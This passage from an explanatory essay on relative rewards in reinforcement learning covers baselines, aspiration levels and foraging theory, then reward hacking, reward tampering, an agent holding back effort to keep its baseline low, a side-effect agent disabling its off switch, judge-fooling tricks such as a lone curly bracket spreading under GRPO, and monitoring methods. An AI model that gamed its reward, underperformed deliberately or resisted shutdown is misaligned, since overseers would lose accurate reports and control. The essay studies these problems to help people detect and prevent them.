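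Dubey and colleagues report that comparison can't be reduced to optimistic initial estimates. But the two are equivalent when the aspiration level is fixed and the agent uses a lookup table, as with any constant shift in reward. Here, an aspiration level of 0.9 has the same effect as keeping the objective reward and starting every estimate at 90. They may have tested different initial estimates.

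### Why the agents left when the food moved

When the food moves, an agent has to stop valuing the food's old location. With γ at 0.99, an aspiration level of 0.95 and full weight on each term used, the estimated value of staying at the food settles at 100 under the objective reward, 5 under comparison, and 1.04 under expectation and comparison together.

Suppose the food then disappears and the learning rate is 0.1. The objective-reward agent lowers its estimate by 0.1% per step, so halving it takes about 690 steps. The comparing agent's estimate falls to zero, the initial value of an untried action, in about 51 steps. The estimate of an agent with both terms reaches zero in about 7 steps.

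The expectation term speeds this up. Because it is subtracted within the objective, it makes the agent give less weight to distant rewards. Collecting terms in the update shows that subtracting $w_2 Q(s,a)$ from the reward is equivalent to ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂) and a higher learning rate. In the world with moving food, the best agent trained on reward minus expectation had a w₂ of 0.9, which gave it an effective discount factor of 0.52.

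The agents with objective reward had no such option, because Dubey and colleagues fixed γ at 0.99 for every agent. A lower γ might have given them some of the same benefit. The researchers leave the interaction between discounting and relative rewards to future work. They also appear to have chosen and scored the best agents on the same 100 worlds, which is a reason for some caution about the combined reward's small lead. Reusing the worlds is much less likely to explain the large gap between comparison and objective reward.

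### When aspirations are too high or options too alike

An aspiration level that is too low can stop an agent from exploring. With an aspiration level of −0.1, every empty square gives a reward of 0.1, so the agent may never look for food.

An aspiration level that is too high can make an agent avoid the food. On a larger, thirteen-by-thirteen grid, even a level of 0.001 eventually had this effect. In a simpler version of this world, each meal returned the agent to its starting area, whose estimated value fell with every visit. The agent began taking long detours before eating, apparently to delay going back. The detours were a learning error, because subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the best policy in a continuing task. In a four-square example with an aspiration level of 0.6, the agent had a poor policy after 60 steps but recovered the best one by step 100.

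Adding the expectation term kept the estimates from falling as far. On the larger grid, it raised the average score from 103 to 130. In the simpler version, lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through raised the score from 132 to 145. Dubey and colleagues say this worked better than adding the expectation term, but they report the same score for both.

Dubey and colleagues also tested agents on bandits with ten arms and 5,000 pulls. When the arms differed widely, comparison raised the total reward from the arms from 4,384 to 4,649. When all the arms gave nearly the same reward, comparison made almost no difference to the total (4,786 against 4,792), but the agent's own reward was negative throughout. If that reward is a crude measure of happiness, as they assume for the sake of argument, the agent was dissatisfied for no benefit. They advise caution in applying the simulations to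 people.

An agent with a fixed aspiration level also did poorly when the arms' average payments drifted at random. It earned 30,880, compared with 32,220 for an agent using the objective reward and 34,609 for one whose aspiration level rose by 0.005 with every pull. The rising level probably helped by making arms the agent had not tried recently more attractive. An arm left untried for 200 pulls still has an estimate based on an aspiration level that was 1 point lower, so it looks about 1 point better than it otherwise would.

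### When everything gets worse

A comparison between options may not show a change that affects all of them. Suppose two levers give 10 and 8 points, and then both rewards fall by 7. The difference is still 2, so an agent that has learned only the difference keeps pulling the first lever for 3 points, even if a machine in the next room gives 6.

In 1976 the biologist Eric Charnov described how an animal could decide when to leave a patch of food. It should stay while the patch yields more food per minute than the animal averages over the whole environment, including travel time. Suppose the walk to the next berry bush takes four minutes and every bush follows the same pattern.

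| Minute at the bush | Berries found in that minute | Average per minute if the animal leaves afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.43 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.33 |

The best time to leave is after the fourth minute, because the fifth would yield only 2 berries, less than the average of 3.5.

Suppose this bush has half as many berries as usual. It yields 3 berries in the third minute, which is below the usual average of 3.5 per minute, so the animal should leave after the second. If every bush has half as many, the average falls to 1.75 and the animal should again stay for four minutes. This bush looks the same in both cases, so the animal needs an up-to-date average for the other bushes to choose correctly. If it still uses the old average when all the bushes are poor, it leaves each one after two minutes and gets 1.5 berries per minute instead of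 1.75.

Charnov's rule also subtracts a reference, but this reference includes what the animal could earn elsewhere. To decide whether to move to another region, the animal would need to compare the two regions' averages. Centred rewards can't help with that, because they average zero in both. Reward centering stores the average separately, so the agent could use it for this decision. A group-relative advantage doesn't retain the group's average score.

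### Values that do not travel

People also learn relative values, which can mislead them when they meet familiar options in a new setting. In 2015 Stefano Palminteri and colleagues proposed that people judge an outcome against the average value of the situation. When the usual outcome is a loss, losing nothing counts as a success, which explains how people can learn to avoid losses. The tendency to judge outcomes this way was stronger when participants also saw what the option they rejected would have given them.

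Sophie Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Palminteri tested the drawback in 2021. Participants learned which symbol to choose in each of several pairs. The prize was 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. In each pair, one symbol won 75% of the time and the other 25%.

| Symbol | Average points | Average minus the pair's average |
|---|---|---|
| Better symbol, 10-point pair | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Worse symbol, 10-point pair | 2.5 | −2.5 |
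| Better symbol, 1-point pair | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Worse symbol, 1-point pair | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The experimenters then mixed the pairs. Participants often chose the symbol worth 0.75 points over the one worth 2.5, as expected from the last column. The researchers explain this with a model that also rescales values by the range of outcomes in each pair. Across eight versions of the experiment, these errors were stronger when the original learning task was easier.

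A relative score can also mislead a program that learns a reward from people's choices. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to reach treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left side of the grid will reappear on the right, near the treasure, so they prefer a path to the left edge. A program that treats this choice as a correct judgement of advantage will infer that the left edge itself is rewarding.

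Marklund and Van Roy instead score each path by the reward collected along it plus the value the person expects from its end point. The false belief then affects only the expected value, so the program can still recover the right reward, but only if the two parts stay separate.

An agent needs only reward differences to choose between actions in one situation, provided it measures them all against the same reference. It also needs the absolute level of reward when it can leave or stop, or when it has to compare options it learned about in different situations. It can recover that level by storing the reference with each relative value. In Bavard's experiment, adding each pair's average reward back to the relative values −2.5 and 0.25 gives 2.5 and 0.75, which restores the correct order.

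## How do these choices affect reward hacking and human oversight?

People who supervise an agent need the absolute level of reward as well as the relative score, because a score measured against a moving reference can look the same whether the agent is improving, getting worse or cheating. The agent may also be able to move the reference. If the objective subtracts the reference from the reward, poor early results can lower the reference and make later rewards larger. If only the learning rule subtracts it, the agent usually gains nothing this way, but relative scores can still help a rare exploit spread.

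### Hacking and tampering

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the formal definition of reward hacking that Joar Skalse and others proposed in 2022. The definition applies to a pair of rewards, the proxy that the agent trains on and the true reward that the designer cares about. The pair is *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return.

This definition depends only on how the two rewards rank policies. A baseline that depends only on the state does not change the proxy's ranking, so it cannot create or remove a loophole, though it can change how soon the agent finds one during training. A reference in the objective can change the ranking. For example, rewarding the heating robot for the rise in temperature created a loophole, last-minute heating, that did not exist when the robot was rewarded for temperature.

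Reward tampering is narrower than reward hacking. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines it as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. An agent can tamper with the reward function, by changing its code or the feedback that trains it, or with the information the function receives. The paper mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. A heating robot that held a match to its thermometer would be tampering with the information instead.

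Overwriting a stored average would also be tampering. Lowering the average by performing badly is closer to ordinary reward hacking, because the reward program still runs as written.

Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to check for such incentives. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a causal path runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. A path alone doesn't prove that the incentive exists. Including a running average in the objective creates such a path, because a good result today raises the average and so lowers tomorrow's reward. Finding out whether the agent gains by holding back requires a calculation.

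### Does it pay to keep the average low?

The following answer is derived here and does not come from a published source. Let $x_t$ be the agent's result at step t and $b_t$ the running average before that step, with a step size of β:

$$r_t = x_t - b_t \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t + \beta\,(x_t - b_t)$$

A result of 1 at step s adds 1 to the reward at that step. It also raises the average by β on the next step, by β(1 − β) on the one after, and so on, and each of these amounts comes off a later reward. In an endless task with discounting, the total weight of the result is

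$$\gamma^s\Big(1 - \beta\gamma\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\big[\gamma(1-\beta)\big]^k\Big) = \gamma^s\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-\beta)}$$

Every result keeps its usual discounted weight $\gamma^s$, multiplied by the same constant. With γ at 0.99 and β at 0.1, the constant is about 0.092. The starting average adds a fixed amount that the agent can't influence, so the relative reward ranks all policies as the absolute reward does, and holding back does not pay. (If β is 1, the reference is simply the previous result and the constant is 1 − γ, the factor found earlier for rewarding changes.)

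The answer is different for a task of T steps without discounting. If the steps are numbered from 0, the deductions after step s stop at the end of the task, and the weight of the result is

$$1 - \beta\sum_{k=0}^{T-2-s}(1-\beta)^k = (1-\beta)^{T-1-s}$$

Here are some of the weights for 20 steps and a β of 0.1.

| Step | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the result | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1 |

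An agent that can succeed only once, and can choose when, gets 7.4 times as much reward by waiting for the last step. But all the weights are positive, so an agent that can succeed at every step should still do so.

This can change when success takes effort. Suppose each success is worth 1 and the effort carries a penalty of 0.3, which the designer subtracts separately, without including it in the average. The agent then works only when the weight is above 0.3, so it idles for the first eight steps and works for the last twelve. Its true net result is 8.4, when working throughout would have given 14. In the endless task it never works, because the weight is only 0.092. A simple fix is to subtract the penalty from the result before computing the average. Each step of work then counts as a net result of 0.7 with a positive weight, and the agent works throughout in both tasks.

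Economists call a similar problem the *ratchet effect*. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes using current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. An enterprise must weigh the reward for doing well now against the tougher targets that will follow. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, describes the standard Soviet case, where a factory that met its plan got a higher target in later years, so the manager had less reason to make an effort. A manager's effort is like the separately deducted cost above, because the manager bears it and the output figures don't include it.

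Economists have found the ratchet effect hard to measure. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of managers' targets, shows that earlier tests can find the effect where there is none. It proposes testing instead whether good performance makes managers see their next targets as harder, and does so with nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019.

An agent learns to hold back only if its learning algorithm accounts for how its actions change the reference. REINFORCE doesn't do this if it subtracts the current average once from the return that follows an action, because later averages never enter the calculation. If a programmer instead subtracts the average from every reward before adding the rewards up, each action's return includes the later deductions it caused, even though the subtraction happens in the training code. Reward centering also subtracts the average from every reward, but it normally uses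 a slow average, which spreads the deduction caused by one good result over many later steps, so it affects nearly all states equally. A fast average would give less protection against learning to hold back.

### What should a side-effect penalty compare with?

A designer who wants an agent to do its task without disturbing anything else can subtract a penalty from the reward based on the difference between the current state of the world and a reference state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) show in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that the choice of reference state can itself create bad incentives.

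In its simplest form, the *relative reachability* penalty is the share of all possible states that the agent could have reached from the reference state but can't reach from the current state. If breaking a vase puts 40 of 100 states out of reach, the penalty is 0.4. A discounted version also counts states that merely take longer to reach.

They tested three references in small grid worlds, with a Q-learning agent and 20 runs per setting. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. In the other, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The table gives the results for the discounted penalty.

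| Reference state | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent takes the sushi away from the customer | The vase stays safe |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The customer eats | The agent saves the vase, then puts it back on the belt |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its last action | The customer eats | The vase stays safe |

With the starting state as the reference, the agent gets a penalty when the customer eats the sushi, because that can't be undone. It therefore stops the customer from eating it, although it could reach the goal just as quickly without touching the dish. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

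The second reference removes that incentive, because the customer would have eaten anyway. But the vase would also have broken anyway, so an intact vase now counts as a deviation. If the penalty is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain, the agent can avoid losing up to 15 points by *offsetting*, which here means saving the vase, collecting the 50 points, and then breaking it.

The third reference, *stepwise inaction*, updates at each step. Saving the vase counts as a change only once, when the agent earns the reward for it. On the next step, the saved vase is part of the reference, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

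A reference state that moves with the agent can again let the agent lower the standard it is measured against. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase later breaks. The vase is still whole just after the agent acts, and by the time it breaks, the reference state also contains a broken vase, so comparing the two states directly never penalises the agent. Krakovna and colleagues address this by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing from each state onward, then comparing the two futures.

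They also point out that the penalty still misses some harm. On a winding road, a driving agent that does nothing will crash, so the penalty ignores any harm that a crash would have caused anyway, such as coffee spilled in the car. The agent has lowered its own reference by driving onto such a road. A better default action, such as following the road, would help, but is difficult to define for every task.

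The reference can also affect whether people can switch the agent off. In another test, an off switch would end the episode before the agent reached its goal, unless the agent disabled the switch. When the reference was the starting state, the agent left the switch alone under every version of the penalty. When the reference was the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, the agent disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses of reachable states, but not if it also counted gains. An agent that stays on can probably reach more states than one that has been switched off, and a penalty that counts only losses ignores this gain. However, penalising gains can also stop an agent from making useful changes. The test worlds are tiny, and Krakovna and colleagues don't claim to have found every bad incentive.

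### How one exploit spreads

In group-relative training, the reference that rewards are compared with is part of the learning rule. Suppose a language model writes eight answers to a hard problem, every honest attempt fails, and a checker wrongly gives full marks to any answer that uses a certain trick. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the scores below.

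| Answers using the trick | Mean raw reward | Advantage of each trick answer | Advantage of each honest answer | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

When each answer's reward is measured relative to its group, training strongly reinforces the first answer that exploits a flaw in the reward. As the exploit becomes common, training reinforces each use of it less but discourages honest answers more, so training still favours the exploit until every answer uses it. After that, comparing answers within the group no longer provides a signal to change the model.

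Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how such tricks spread when another language model grades the answers. Some of these judges accept a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a maths problem. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the first trick to spread would be the one that initially earns the most rewards per training step. They call this number the trick's *exposure*, and calculate it by multiplying the share of answers that use the trick, the share of those that the judge accepts, and the 256 answers in each step. A trick that makes up 4% of answers and fools the judge half the time has an exposure of about 5, while one that makes up only 0.3% of answers has an exposure of about 0.7, even if it fools the judge 90% of the time.

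A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained against seven judges in 36 main runs. A trick took hold in 12 of these runs. The first trick to take hold was always the one with the highest exposure, but it was the judge's biggest weakness in only 6 runs. No trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

A large advantage for a rare trick makes no difference if the model never produces the trick. Lyu and colleagues found such tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model, and runs that started without any added tricks showed no exploitation within 300 steps. So they planted the tricks by fine-tuning the model on examples, which made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs. In six later runs the share was at most 3.8%, and the predictions still held. The experiments provide more evidence about which planted trick wins than about how often a model would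 discover one unaided.

Tricks took hold only on hard problems. Early in training, the judges that were easy to fool accepted about 21% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted trick had about 2.6 times the advantage on a hard problem. Most of that gap doesn't come from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean alone leaves 0.79 for the hard problem and 0.36 for the easy one, a ratio of 2.2. On an easy problem an honest answer earns the same full marks, so the trick offers less of an improvement, whatever the method. (The two sets of problems also came from somewhat different sources, which may account for part of the difference.)

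The moving group mean also helps explain why one trick can replace another. Once most of a group uses the first trick, the mean rises to the rate at which the judge accepts that trick, and only a trick that the judge accepts more often can still score above the mean on average. In all six runs where a second trick later became common, the judge accepted it more often than the first.

Hacks can also spread without relative scoring. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse a model trained to raise its plain acceptance rate, with no group comparison. The checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. They find that two effects determine whether the share of hacks among accepted answers grows. First, hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so the update favours them more as they become more common. Second, the changes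 that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones can add to the growth if they help hacks even more than correct answers, or slow or reverse it if they help hacks less.

### Keeping a suspicious score out of the baseline

If a monitor suspects one answer in a group and only that answer's advantage is shrunk, the other answers' advantages are still distorted, because the suspicious score has already shifted the group's mean and standard deviation. In the second row of the table, each of the seven honest answers would still have an advantage of −0.38, however large the suspicious score was.

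*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of suspicious scores before computing the baseline. It scores every answer in two ways and gives an answer less weight the more its training score exceeds the second score. Suppose one answer gets its high training score through a trick and is given a weight of 0.01. Using this weight in an ordinary mean and standard deviation would still leave the trick answer with an advantage of 0.26. The paper's method also limits how much any answer can influence the update, which keeps the trick answer's advantage to at most 0.01 and changes no honest answer's advantage by more than about 0.0014.

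In a test on medical questions, the training judge marked answers against a checklist and the second judge did not. A third judge, not used in training, scored the model's answers 0.32 on average, up from 0.27. The share of answers that claimed too much fell from 24.6% to 22.0%. The gains are modest, and the method needs two scores for every answer. It also fails if both scores are wrong by the same amount, because they then agree.

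### What centred scores hide from an overseer

The average advantage, shown in the table's last column, is zero in every row, so a log that kept only the advantages would have the same average before the trick appeared, while it spread and after it had taken over. At the end, every individual advantage is also zero, as it was at the start, when the model was failing without cheating. The mean raw reward rises from 0 to 1 over the same period, which could at least prompt an overseer to ask why.

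Storing the raw rewards, or each group's mean and standard deviation alongside its advantages, adds almost no overhead. With reward centering, the running average can be stored instead, and a sudden jump in it is worth investigating.

Studying the trained model's behaviour can't replace these records, because it doesn't reveal the level of reward. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a reward by comparing a model's answers before and after training. An answer that training made more common must have scored well compared with other answers to the same prompt. The formula contains an unknown constant for each prompt, which cancels when answers to that prompt are compared. The method can therefore identify features that inflate scores, such as needless length, and it did so with a precision above 90%. However, it can't show whether the answers to a prompt were good or bad overall.

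Raw reward also has a serious limit, because it rises both when the model improves and when it learns to hack the checker. Suppose a checker accepts 70% of a model's answers and half of those are hacks, so 35% of all answers are correct. Later it accepts 90%, but 80% of those are hacks, so only 18% of all answers are correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect this from the training record alone, even if the record contains every prompt, answer, mark and gradient, because training would have produced the same record if all the accepted answers had been correct. For the same reason, no method that relies only on this record can guarantee fewer hacks without risking a loss of correct answers.

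Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers to see whether they are really correct. In the example, an audit of 100 accepted answers would find about 50 hacks at first and 80 later. They also use the audits in training to apply a correction that makes hacks less likely and correct answers more likely. In their test with a language model, correctness fell while the checker's reward rose, and the correction reversed this. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the checker's reward for hacks.

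The proof assumes that the monitor has no information about correctness beyond the checker's marks, so other evidence can help. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a score that is higher when a model needs less of its reasoning to earn the reward. When a three-billion-parameter Qwen model began to exploit a loophole, this score rose sharply along with the reward, under both RLOO and GRPO. The score drifted down for a GRPO-trained model that didn't exploit the loophole. A rise is a reason to look more closely, but a model could also need less reasoning because it has improved at the task.

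An overseer can also test the model at intervals on a fixed set of problems with trusted answers. The problems and the marking stay the same, so the scores remain comparable throughout training. The trainer should keep these problems out of training, because the model could otherwise learn to exploit them too.

### Does the zero point of reward shape what an agent wants?

Some of these worries assume that a trained agent pursues reward itself. Everitt and colleagues see no principled reason why an advanced system designed to maximise reward could not discover how to tamper with it, since people can see how such exploits would work. Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, thinks that agents trained by methods such as REINFORCE and PPO are unlikely to have reward as their main aim, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. In his example, a robot rewarded for putting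 rubbish in a bin learns to notice rubbish and pick it up. If it later learns that pressing a button produces the reward, it has no particular motive to do so, because training never strengthened thoughts about the button.

Turner accepts that a learner guaranteed to find the best policy would eventually press the button, but real agents don't explore every option. A sceptical commenter on the essay agrees that trained policies may not purely optimise anything, but stresses that training typically searches for policies that earn a lot of reward. Lyu and colleagues' results fit both positions. Their model adopted a trick only after producing it and being rewarded, but that was enough for the trick to take over.

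In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes considers agents that plan with a learned model of the world. The learning algorithm adjusts how desirable the agent finds the things it was thinking about only when a reward differs from what the agent expected. The first concept that predicts a reward therefore tends to keep the credit, even if the agent later learns that the reward signal itself predicts it just as well. Byrnes expects that such an agent might desire reward among other things, but is less likely to desire only reward.

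The two accounts have different implications for the zero point. Suppose one robot gets 10 points for binning rubbish and 0 for failing, while another gets 0 for binning it and −10 for failing. On Turner's account, the zero point matters only if it changes which actions training strengthens. If the algorithm subtracts an accurate baseline, the advantages are the same for both robots, so they should turn out alike. Without a baseline, training strengthens the first robot's successes and weakens the second robot's failures. The average update is the same, but the robots may form different habits early on, as the bandit learners with high and low baselines did.

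On Byrnes's account, the zero point could matter more, because the agent's expectations need a starting value. If that value is zero, a robot rewarded for success gets more reward than it expects when it succeeds, so rubbish in the bin becomes more desirable to it. A robot penalised for failure gets less than it expects when it fails, so rubbish on the floor becomes less desirable. Both would clean the room during training, but in a new situation the first might bring in rubbish to put in the bin, and the second might avoid rooms with dirty floors. This is a conjecture from the theory and needs experimental testing.

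The zero point has a clearer effect when the agent can influence how long a task lasts, because a positive reward at every step favours longer episodes. Training will then favour behaviour that stops people from switching the agent off, whether or not the agent thinks about reward. A designer who adds a constant to every reward should therefore check how this affects the agent's behaviour around shutdown.

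### A desire for full marks

If training sometimes rewards cheating, developers might still influence which motive it strengthens. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving a model, before reinforcement learning, a desire to score well on the current task. When the model cheats in training, the update should strengthen this fairly harmless desire instead of a more dangerous one, such as a desire for power. After deployment, developers would tell the model that it will get full marks whatever it does. The desire would then no longer influence the model's behavior, and the model could follow its other motives, which the developers hope are good.

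A promise of full marks can satisfy a model's desire only if that desire is for an absolute score with a maximum, not if it is to beat other answers or the model's own past average. Timing also matters. Metoyer's agents could satisfy their own needs during training, and almost none of them learned the task. Redwood Research would satisfy the desire only after training, which avoids that problem, but a model that has learned to try hard for marks may stop trying once it has them.

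The proposal is meant to work alongside *inoculation prompting*, in which trainers tell the model that it may exploit the reward. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025) found that some wider misalignment remained even with these prompts, and that the models still hacked rewards after training.

Redwood Research also lists ways its proposal could fail. Strengthening a model's desire for marks might lead to more cheating in training, or push out the good motives that are supposed to take over later. A model may also learn a trick as a reflex, and promising it full marks would not stop that. Redwood Research was still running its first experiments when it made the proposal.
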